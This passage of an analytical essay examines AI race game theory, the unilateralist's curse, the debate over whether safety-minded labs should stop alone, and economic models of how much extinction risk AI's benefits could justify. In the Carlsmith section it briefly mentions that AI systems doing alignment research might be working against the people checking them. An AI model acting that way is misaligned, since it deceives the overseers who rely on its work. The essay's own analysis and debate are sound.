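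The paper's formulas show how bad states must think a catastrophe would be for each change to occur. For two equally capable states, with W = 1 and uncertainty at the low level the paper uses for "informed enemies", the result is Preemption if C is below about 1.6, Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony if it is above 8.9. A state that thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as a safe win is good would therefore pause whatever its rival did. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers the boundaries to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state gains less by sprinting when the sprint may not decide the race.

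When one state has a lead, the laggard needs a higher C before it will pause. If C is 3, two equal states are in Trust. If one of them instead has a lead large enough to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, the leader will pause regardless, but the laggard will race unless C rises above about 3.6. At a C of 3, the situation therefore becomes Subversion.

Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, calls Amodei's September essay "a Subversion document" because it assumes that China will not stop and proposes to hold it back with chip controls. Sinha objects that in the Leuven model Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and that losing chips does not make it more afraid. This is correct, and a wider gap even makes the laggard slightly less willing to pause. But chip controls could still make the world safer, even if they persuade no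 one to stop, because a wider gap also makes the laggard less likely to win. In the example above, a laggard that races against a paused leader wins 38 per cent of the time, which puts the risk of catastrophe at about 6 per cent. If the gap doubles, the laggard wins less than 8 per cent of the time and the risk falls to about 1 per cent.

In Tan's model, by contrast, no amount of shared harm slows the race, because the harm does not affect any player's decision. It matters in the Leuven model because a state can lower the risk by pausing, since it causes no catastrophe if it pauses and still wins. Much of the disagreement about whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the other side does, is about whether a player's own choice changes the risk. A model from RAND suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*,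 a post on LessWrong, makes the payoffs depend on the chance of losing control and argues that the usual description is wrong.

The Leuven result is encouraging but rests on generous assumptions. A real pause would not remove all the risk, the 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys, and the researchers expect more players to leave less room for a pause. They also treat each state as a single rational actor that chooses once.

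In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two profit-seeking firms adjust their speed over time, rather than choosing once, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both are exposed to a disaster that would end their profits. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between. In the pacing pattern, which involves no government or promise, the leader runs a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then waits while the follower races to catch up. Once both are level with safety research, they advance at its speed.

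Pacing becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to what they see. Frontier developers watch each other for years, so the later model, which lets firms react, is probably the better guide to whether they should be open about their internal systems.

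### When a safer developer makes the world less safe

In all these models, developers affect each other's safety, and a company that applies the test s > b can easily leave this out. Suppose that without a certain developer the world has a 0.6 chance of a safe outcome. The developer enters. It has a 0.3 chance of winning, and if it wins, a 0.8 chance that its AI is safe. But its entry makes its rivals hurry, and their chance of building safely falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The new total is

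0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59

If the developer compares its own 0.8 with the baseline of 0.6, it passes easily. But its joining lowers the world's safety from 0.6 to 0.59. The correct value of s is therefore 0.59, which fails because it is below the baseline.

Entry helps only if the rivals' chance stays above (0.6 − 0.24)/0.7, or about 0.514, so the entrant can lower it by up to 8.6 points before doing harm. A smaller company with a 0.1 chance of winning can lower it by only 2.2 points, because its own good work will probably not decide the outcome, while the hurry it causes affects everyone.

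The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* gives a rough idea of whether 8.6 points is a lot. When teams don't know anyone's capability and are already cutting safety, adding one team to n existing teams multiplies everybody's safety by n/(n + 1). Three rivals at 0.6 would then fall to 0.45, and the total would drop to about 0.56 even if the newcomer stayed at 0.8. The newcomer would break even only with six rivals. Real companies may react much less, since they were already racing hard before the newcomer arrived.

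The result is different if the newcomer makes its rivals safer, as in Anthropic's "race to the top". If the rivals' chance of building a safe system rises from 0.6 to 0.65, the total chance of safe AI becomes 0.24 + 0.455, or about 0.70, and the world would be better off even if the newcomer's own system had only a 0.49 chance of being safe. The decision can therefore depend on the newcomer's effect on its rivals, and companies have much less evidence about that effect than about their own models.

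Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify these reactions. He models three labs during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Gan takes both figures as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer them as estimates. If a common rule set the labs' research effort at the level best for them jointly, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 per cent.

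When only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the world gets only part of the reduction in risk. Gan adds that the rivals' response depends on how the prize works, and that they might not slow down at all. The credible promise in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore seems less powerful, though its effect has the same direction in Gan's calibration. Gan also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, if the industry's total hazard at a given research effort stays the same.

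Labs in Gan's model go too fast because each bears only part of the risk it creates and each wants to come first. Removing the contest for first place would close more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. That share falls to 69 per cent if the starting risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, and removing the other cause first makes the contest look less important. Even so, making companies pay for the harm they risk would probably not be enough while the prize for winning remained.

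For the same reason, Gan is doubtful about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Audits could lower the risk at a given speed, but each company would still gain as much as before by going faster.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers who cared only about the common good could still go ahead too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, using examples such as a country that decides alone to cool the planet by releasing particles into the air.

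If each of N agents has an independent probability p of wrongly approving a harmful action, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five developers and a 20 per cent chance of error each, this gives the 67 per cent mentioned earlier. This can happen even if no developer is biased, because the outcome depends on the developer with the highest estimate of the action's value. As a group grows, the average of its independent estimates gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate gets further above it.

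One of the paper's historical cases resembles premise 3. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and helped to start Britain's project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat, which in the terms used here means that his estimate of r was too high.

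Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, and describe three ways to follow it. One is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding. AI companies may need legal help to do this, and Amodei's September plan included an antitrust waiver so that they could agree on limits. But sharing hazardous information can be dangerous, and people who have seen the same facts may still disagree.

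An agent that can't consult the others can still correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In the paper's example, true values and errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act if it estimates the action's value at anything above zero, but one of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and one of four only if it is above 1. By this reasoning, a developer that thinks its chance of a safe outcome is just over the threshold should usually wait.

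The remaining remedy is for each developer to defer to the group, through existing law or a majority vote, even when it privately disagrees. If five developers voted, and each independently had a 20 per cent chance of error, a majority would wrongly approve the system about 6 per cent of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on safety guidelines.

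*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history favours people who acted without permission, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle does not clearly pass this historical test. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of those with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember, and that earlier societies suppressed so much independent action that the curse may have been a useful corrective. The historical record also could not include a gamble that ended in human extinction, because no one would have survived to look back on it.

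Two other assumptions of the model fit AI less well. The model assumes that agents want what is best for everyone, but AI companies also want money and position. These motives make it more likely that some company goes ahead, and they give companies little reason to defer to a vote. The model also assumes that the action has the same value whoever takes it, but a company that claims to be safer than its rivals denies this. If its claim is true, it may be right to build AI when its rivals would be wrong to.

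The developers' errors are also unlikely to be independent, because researchers move between the companies, use similar tests and read the same papers. If all five developers always made the same errors, the chance that at least one wrongly went ahead would be 20 per cent instead of 67 per cent, but a vote would not reduce it, because all five would be wrong together.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents largely escape the unilateralist's curse if they treat other people's inaction as evidence. A scientist who notices that nineteen colleagues have declined to publish something should wonder what they know. Frontier developers get no such warning, because their rivals are all building too. They might even take this as evidence that building is safe, although each rival may be building only because the others are.

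The curse also applies when a plan needs everyone's agreement, because any one party can block it, as a single permanent member can veto a resolution in the UN Security Council. If a coordinated pause requires every leading developer to take part, the one most confident in its own AI can prevent it. The same overestimate that would lead one company to build too soon can therefore also keep the others from stopping.

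## Scott Alexander's case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, would like all the leading developers to pause together but doubts they will. In autumn 2026 he published *Against SURA*, an essay aimed at people who want safety-minded companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness".

Under SURA, as Alexander defines it, companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Employees who take it seriously should quit, whether they work on safety or on making models more capable, and even if they think their employer is morally better than its competitors. Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others, such as China, keep going. He also defines SURA as having no plan for what happens if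 the race continues.

Alexander had distinguished joint pauses from solitary ones before. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue he wrote in March 2026, one speaker proposes that China and the United States both stop training new models, and the other keeps answering as though the United States would stop alone. In *Open Thread 424*, written the same month, he called it reasonable for protesters to ask each AI company to stop if every other AI company in the world agreed to. He thought such an agreement so unlikely that the protests would mainly raise awareness.

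### Plan A and Plan C

Alexander sorts strategies into Plan A, which covers everything that works towards a global pause, and Plan C, which covers whatever people do if no pause comes. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes one example of Plan A, in which manufacturers would spend about ten years making only chips that can run existing models but can't train new ones.

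Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, breaks Plan C into four steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). First, the companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together, or alone if there is only one such company. They then put all their effort into making one system safe. Finally, they release it, in Alexander's words, "at the last possible moment" before less careful companies catch up.

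Alexander thinks Plan A is better and wants people to pursue it. But he expects it to fail, so a large share of the futures that turn out well will depend on Plan C. Plan A needs public concern, informed politicians and technology for detecting cheating, while Plan C needs companies full of people who care about alignment. He would support Plan A while keeping Plan C workable. He argues that SURA ruins Plan C for the sake of a better chance at Plan A.

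The trade can be put in numbers. Let p be the chance of a global pause, A the chance of a safe outcome with one and C the chance without one. If careful people leave and C falls by d, the chance of a pause has to rise by

(1 − p) × d / (A − C + d)

for the world to be no worse off. Take p = 10 per cent, A = 93 per cent and C = 73 per cent, which together give the 25 per cent chance of doom that Alexander believes in. (The split is only an illustration.) If departures lower C by five points, they must raise the chance of a pause by 18 points, from 10 per cent to 28. Somebody who puts C at 10 per cent and leaves the other figures alone needs a rise of only five points. People who think Plan C is nearly hopeless therefore have much less to lose by abandoning it.

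Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the likely failure of Plan A is Alexander's strongest point. He agrees that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone followed it, but he isn't convinced that a few resignations do. On the numbers above, each small loss to Plan C must be offset by a gain about four and a half times as large in the chance of a pause, however few people leave. Some departures could still achieve this, because people differ in how much their work helps Plan C and how much attention their leaving attracts. Jacob Coxon trained models and made headlines around the world when he resigned. An alignment researcher who left quietly would hurt Plan C without helping Plan A.

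### Where the 90 per cent comes from

Alexander gave his most optimistic figure in an exchange with Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong. Alexander said a really good version of Plan C, which he called "Plan C+", had an over 90 per cent chance of working. Habryka found it extremely wild to think anyone would solve alignment alone with an expected lead of 6 to 12 months. He thought Alexander was betting everything on his friends building "the machine gods" unilaterally.

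Alexander explained how he arrived at the number. His overall p(doom) is 25 per cent, and he put the risk under a really good Plan C at a little less than half that, because it would be a much better world than the one he expects. That makes the risk about 12 per cent, which leaves an 88 per cent chance of success. The small discrepancy hardly matters in an estimate this rough.

The method matters more, because it adjusts an existing opinion for better circumstances without any claim about what researchers would achieve during those months. Someone who started with a p(doom) of 80 per cent and made the same adjustment would give Plan C+ only slightly more than a 60 per cent chance. Habryka starts out far more pessimistic about alignment, so the calculation gives him no reason to change his mind. The 90 per cent also describes a future that Alexander thinks is unusually good, so a company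 can't quote it as the odds for what it is doing now.

Mowshowitz accepts much of Alexander's picture of what success would look like. Developers would rely on a series of ordinary safety methods until AI could take over the alignment research, and the results might then reinforce themselves. He thinks this is possible, but the methods may not work, and he expects the companies to carry them out badly, judging by their performance so far. Even if they solve alignment, people might still do something disastrous with the resulting systems. He can easily see how someone could arrive at a p(doom) above 90 per cent.

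Alexander and Mowshowitz also disagree about what training does to a model. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks models inherit virtue by learning to imitate people. Mowshowitz calls this highly misleading at best, because it implies that a model is good until later training on tasks with checkable answers corrupts it.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some support to Habryka's other objection, which is about the length of the lead. It puts China about six or seven months behind, near the bottom of Habryka's range. The nearest careless company may also be American, and only a few months behind. If a careful company is three months ahead of such a rival, it has only three months for alignment, and any mistake that takes a month to correct uses up a third of that time.

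### How much worse the world would be without the careful company

Alexander's argument depends on the companies he trusts being much safer than the ones that would replace them. If they are only slightly safer, their leaving does little harm, and even a modest increase in the chance of a pause can outweigh that harm.

Buterin questions how Plan C divides AI developers into good guys and bad guys. He considers it the same in practice as a more openly nationalist plan from an American technology entrepreneur. Both rest on the reasoning that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do. Buterin has counted Alexander among his heroes since his teens, and he accepts that Plan C is the more thoughtful version. But he sympathises with laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their models for anyone to download, and under Plan C many of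 them would probably count as rivals to outrun.

The baseline also depends on how fast those rivals would move with nobody to follow. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American ones. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have proved, and pick up ideas from publications, gossip and espionage. The article compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves effort by staying close behind another.

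If the whole American industry slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably keep its lead. The effect would be weaker if one company stopped alone, since Chinese companies could still copy the others. But copying is also a problem for Plan C, which begins with the careful companies racing to widen their lead. Each advance gives the companies behind them something new to copy, so their lead may grow by less than they advance.

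### Whether stopping changes what others do

Mowshowitz thinks resigning and raising the alarm obviously works. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he calls Coxon's resignation the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people voice an opinion they had kept to themselves because others have voiced it. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, finds that this kind of pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort. He says this is because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear their staff will decide the companies are the bad guys.

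The events of 2026 fit that account. In March, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In September, after insiders warned of the danger, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace. But the Hugging Face attack had also just caused widespread alarm, and nobody can say how much of the change would have happened if Coxon had stayed.

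There is less evidence that the alarm brought a global pause closer. Nautilus reports that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. A company executive's call for a slowdown is some progress towards Plan A, but the plan needs governments to act.

Wiblin's evidence supports people who stay as well as those who leave, because it includes staff who object loudly from inside. If a company fears losing its researchers, each of them has some influence as long as they might leave. Resigning ends that influence, but if nobody ever resigned, the company would soon stop worrying about it.

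Irving objects that Alexander attacks a weak version of the idea, and says Alexander admits this deep in his essay. In the reversible pause Irving defends, the company moves its capability researchers to alignment or products. It also defines the pause in its own terms, which is easier than writing a definition that suits every company. The careful people stay together, so Plan C is damaged less. If C falls by one point instead of five in the earlier example, the chance of a pause has to rise by about four points instead of 18.

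Irving also denies that asking a company to promise to stop if others do is simpler than asking it to stop alone. To keep the promise, its managers would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had really stopped, and companies don't usually act on evidence like that. A company that pauses on its own doesn't face that problem until it has to decide whether to resume.

### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

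Alexander was writing partly about people like the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, mostly studying the risks of AI. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

Much of what he wrote reads like reasons to refuse the job. He thinks that what companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing or contributing to that. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person. He also hasn't found an adequate plan for building superintelligence. Every plan he knows relies on luck or on weaker AI systems solving the problem, even though people would struggle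 to check the work and the systems might be working against them.

Carlsmith does not think that AI's medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk of building it. He suspects this is true even for someone who cares only about people alive now, since waiting at least a few years for safety research to advance would be better for them. A double-digit risk allows up to a 90 per cent chance of a safe outcome, so he may well accept that the odds are better than even, but he does not think this justifies building AI. He thinks the only viable justification is that somebody else might build it anyway, and he adds that people can misuse that argument too, for instance because they want to be part of the action.

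He thinks all this is compatible with joining. A wiser and better coordinated world, he argues, would not let any company build superintelligence yet, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic should shut down while others continue. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic. The company can study frontier models and share the results, publish demonstrations of alarming behaviour, and support regulation.

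Alexander is less sure of this than he would like. In the footnotes he points out that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and that the company may do harm by gathering so many safety researchers in one place. But he thinks his own decision doesn't depend on this, because although someone who joins a harmful organisation normally strengthens what it does, their particular work can have the opposite effect.

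Reactions to Carlsmith's essay were mixed. One commenter thought it read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic. In an interview with Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, said she had called Carlsmith a sellout. She holds that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. Her view does not address the question Carlsmith was trying to answer, which is whether a serious person could do more good by working there.

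Another commenter asked what would make it right for Anthropic to drop out. Carlsmith had written that the time might come, and that he wished he were more confident the company would then do it, but he gave no test for recognizing that time. He was also wary of stories in which Anthropic does good things at a crippling cost to its business, and dropping out would cost it more than anything else in those stories.

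His position depends on Anthropic's willingness to support limits on the whole industry. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written while he worked at Anthropic, Carlsmith (2026) treats the ability to restrain AI development as one of three requirements for safety, along with progress in safety methods and the ability to judge risk. Wiblin reports that Anthropic later circulated a draft federal law that would make such restraint very difficult. The Commerce Secretary would have to prove to a single court in Washington that a risk was imminent, and an order to stop training would expire after 45 days. States would also lose the power to halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

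If Wiblin describes the draft accurately, one of the benefits Carlsmith lists is smaller than he hoped. It might still be larger than anything Anthropic's rivals would offer instead. But a person who joins a company for its influence on regulation should consider what regulation the company asks for.

### A lesser harm to prevent a greater one

Even if Alexander were right about Plan C, some people would still refuse to take part, because they share Mowshowitz's view that having rivals doesn't excuse building something that might kill everyone. Alexander compared taking part to using frontier models, which also gives the industry some support. Mowshowitz was appalled by the comparison and replied that one person's subscription makes a tiny economic difference, while a developer's employees are building the dangerous thing themselves.

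Philosophers often test this kind of refusal with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths pulls the lever. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die may still pull it, but only if doing so saves enough people for each person killed.

To apply that ratio to AI, suppose a company's own system would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and its rivals' systems would have a 30 per cent chance if the company stayed out. Building would prevent one and a half times as much expected harm as it caused. A person who would kill one to save five, but not to save two, should refuse to build. If the company's own risk were 3 per cent instead, building would prevent ten times as much expected harm as it caused, and the same person could accept that.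 If a company's own risk is above 50 per cent, the ratio can't reach two, because its rivals' risk can't exceed 100 per cent.

The comparison is unfair to the company in one respect, though, because the person on the side track would have been safe if nobody had touched the lever, while an AI catastrophe threatens the same people whoever causes it. In a closer version, the trolley would have a 30 per cent chance of killing five people, and pulling the lever would reduce the chance to 20 per cent for the same five. Hardly anyone would object to pulling that lever. So if the figures are right, the company has a good answer to the charge that it sacrifices some people for others.

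Alexander's case has a weaker answer to the charge that it helps create the danger it is meant to reduce. Unlike a runaway trolley, AI companies have people in charge, and they may be speeding up because of each other. Buterin makes this point using an old essay in which Alexander praised "asymmetric weapons" such as logical argument, because they work better for people who are right. Violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks Plan C belongs with violence, since every side can believe it is the good one and race for that reason. Alexander could reply that his plan also requires the winner to stop and work on safety, which a careless company wouldn't do. But such a company could still take the plan's first step, which is to race.

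Buterin wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. That standard seems to imply that all developers should stop. Carlsmith had considered a similar argument a year earlier, and answered that some companies in the race intended to continue whatever others did. A developer's choice can only set an example for people who might follow it. Carlsmith wrote this before the chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, so the number who might follow looks larger now.

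A developer can also satisfy Buterin's standard without stopping alone. If every developer kept a promise to stop once the others did, the race would end, and a careful company would lose nothing by promising if its rivals refused. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed to something like this in principle by March, according to *Open Thread 424*, while Anthropic had expressed interest without committing. But developers could all wait for somebody else to go first, and Irving's reversible pause is one way to start.

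For an employee, the nearest philosophical case is probably one that Bernard Williams published in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, hears of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a keener man who will push the research along faster. George should take the job if only consequences matter. Williams objected that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and that George would have to act against convictions he has built his life around.

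Carlsmith is in a better position than George in one way, since his job is to make the product safer and George could only slow his laboratory down. He also believes that at least some safety researchers at AI companies are morally right to be there, though he calls this only a reasonably strong intuition. Mowshowitz would let a large enough benefit outweigh the moral rule, so he and Alexander disagree partly about the size of the benefit. A better estimate of what happens when careful people leave could bring them closer, but it wouldn't sway someone who thinks the work is wrong whatever its benefits.

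## How much extinction risk growth could justify

People who think AI's benefits can justify some risk of extinction still have to say how much. In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. His examples included the true quantum theory of gravity, what came before the Big Bang, and why anything exists. He said his own Faust parameter might be as high as 0.02.

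That means building AI only if the chance that it is safe is at least 98 per cent. It implies that extinction would be 49 times as bad as the answers would be good. Aaronson was counting only knowledge as a benefit, so someone who also wanted AI to cure diseases could accept a higher risk.

Some readers took the 2 per cent as Aaronson's estimate of the danger. The next month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that he had meant only the risk he would accept. He then estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, also at about 2 per cent. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with "extreme caution".

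On the first estimate alone, Aaronson would be exactly at his limit. The second puts him below it, because if AI is as likely to prevent an extinction as to cause one, building it does not change the total risk. He already thought civilisation had much more than a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe this century from nuclear war, climate change and other dangers.

### Never betting everything

Aaronson had also compared opponents of AI to the campaigners who held back nuclear power and so, in his view, left the world more dependent on fossil fuels. Scott Alexander agreed about nuclear power and said that technology in general is an excellent bet. But he argued that nobody should stake everything on a bet, however good, and that building something that could destroy the world does exactly that.

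Alexander based this on the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to gamble. Suppose a gambler wins with probability p, and each bet either doubles the stake or loses it. If the gambler always stakes a fraction f of their wealth, a win multiplies that wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, its long-run growth rate is

p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

which is highest when f = 2p − 1. The gambler should therefore stake nothing at even odds, half at 75 per cent, and everything only when certain to win.

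In Alexander's example, a gambler with $1,000 has a 75 per cent chance of winning each bet. Betting everything five times yields about $7,600 on average, but leaves a 76 per cent chance of having nothing. After 50 such bets, the chance of having any money left is less than one in a million. A gambler who bets half each time never goes broke, and their wealth typically grows by about 14 per cent a bet.

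Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, took the opposite view. According to Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Bankman-Fried and his co-founders thought people should accept an endless series of double-or-nothing bets because only expected value matters.

Alexander's argument works well against accepting even odds as a general policy. If humanity tried ten technologies like AI, each with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, it would have one chance in 1,024 of surviving them all. AI development can instead be described as a series of smaller bets, one for each model, with people learning from each before making the next, but only while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe.

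The Kelly rule applies less clearly to a single decision. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* recommends it for successive bets made with the same money, and recommends maximising expected value for many independent bets that all pay out at once. Launching the first superintelligence fits neither case. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* considers a one-time offer of Alexander's 75 per cent gamble, and says most people's first idea of how much to stake is far too low. The right amount depends on how much the gambler values extra money.

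*Kelly* is *(just) about logarithmic utility* objects even to the usual argument from repeated bets. The plan that argument supports is the best one for a typical run of luck, but it may not be the best once unusual runs are included. Without the argument, the Kelly rule is only advice for people who value each doubling of their wealth equally. For them, losing everything is infinitely bad, because no number of doublings could make up for it.

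Applied strictly to AI, the rule would therefore forbid any risk of extinction. Alexander doesn't go that far. He points out that even the first vaccination had a minute chance of creating a pathogen that killed everybody, and he would find it depressing if nobody ever tried to build AI. His argument supports a high threshold but can't determine how high it should be.

### Charles Jones's model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculated thresholds by treating extinction as a very large but finite loss. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones imagines a society that can use AI to grow richer for as long as it likes, at the risk of killing everyone. AI makes consumption per person grow by 10 per cent a year, compared with an average of 2 per cent in the United States over the past 150 years. The risk of extinction is 1 per cent a year in one version and 2 per cent in another. Jones says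 he made up both figures to illustrate the trade-off.

The society chooses T, the number of years to run AI. If g is the growth rate and δ the yearly extinction risk, consumption rises by a factor of e^(gT) and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and risk in the model arrive at once, and survivors keep the higher consumption forever.

One more year of AI is worthwhile if the extra consumption outweighs the added risk to life. Jones starts from a standard value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left. That comes to $250,000 per year of life, or about six times the average person's annual consumption of $40,000. A 1 per cent risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. A 2 per cent risk is as bad as losing 12 per cent, so the society should never start.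 The loss equals the gain at a yearly risk of about 1.7 per cent.

Even at a 1 per cent risk, the society should eventually stop, because as people become richer, further consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. It should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, since the expected loss from a 1 per cent risk then equals the gain from growth.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which economists often measure with a number called gamma (γ). The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, as in the Kelly rule. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at γ = 3 it adds a quarter as much.

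Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. At γ = 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c times annual consumption, which reaches 10 when c is about 55. At γ = 2 it is worth 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is only 1.57. Jones's results are:

| Risk aversion (γ) | Consumption when AI stops, if the risk is 1% a year | Years of AI | Total extinction risk accepted | Risk accepted if it is 2% a year |
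|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% | None |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% | None |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% | None |

Most of the fall in accepted risk happens just above γ = 1. By the same formulas, the society accepts a total risk of 20 per cent at γ = 1.1 and 8 per cent at γ = 1.5. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a person's life. On Jones's scale, where being dead has a utility of 0 and a year of average American life 6, the limit is 7 at γ = 2 and 6.5 at γ = 3. Unlimited wealth would then improve life by only a sixth or a twelfth, so the society would accept only a small risk of extinction to get it.

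In the model, accepting a 50 per cent risk can be justified, but only when γ is close to 1. With log utility (γ = 1) and a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, the society would run AI for 140 years, until consumption was 1.2 million times today's, and accept a total risk of about 50 per cent. At γ = 2, it would never accept a total risk above about 5.4 per cent, whatever the yearly risk.

Jones's society and the Kelly gambler both have log utility, so they value extra wealth in the same way. The society is reckless and the gambler cautious because Jones gives extinction a utility of zero, while the gambler treats losing everything as infinitely bad. Anyone who uses the Kelly rule to argue against AI has therefore already assumed that no benefit could make up for extinction.

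Poorer people would also accept more risk. At γ = 2, somebody with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times their own annual consumption, compared with six times for the average American. A yearly risk of 2 per cent is therefore as bad for them as losing 5 per cent of their consumption, so they would run AI at that risk and the average American would not. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, they would accept a total risk of about 11 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the average American.

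Ownership may also matter. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) finds that when households can't use financial markets to insure against displacement by AI, they may reject AI development that would benefit society as a whole.

### Longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With it, growth rises to 10 per cent, or consumption becomes infinite at once, an extreme case that Jones calls a singularity. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The highest acceptable risks are:

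| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, infinite wealth adds only about two percentage points to the acceptable risk, while halving the death rate adds 24. Extra consumption is worth less the more people already have, but an extra year of life is worth about as much as a year lost to extinction. By Jones's formula, halving the death rate would justify a 26 per cent risk at γ = 2 even if AI did not increase growth.

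A company that promises cures therefore has a much better argument than one that promises wealth, provided the cures depend on the dangerous system. If safer AI could find the same cures, they would not be a reason to build the riskier kind.

Jones's 2023 paper counts future generations. In its first model they don't change the acceptable risk, because they would lose everything in an extinction but would all be richer with AI. In the second, giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would mean a larger loss. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent, because every later generation would live longer.

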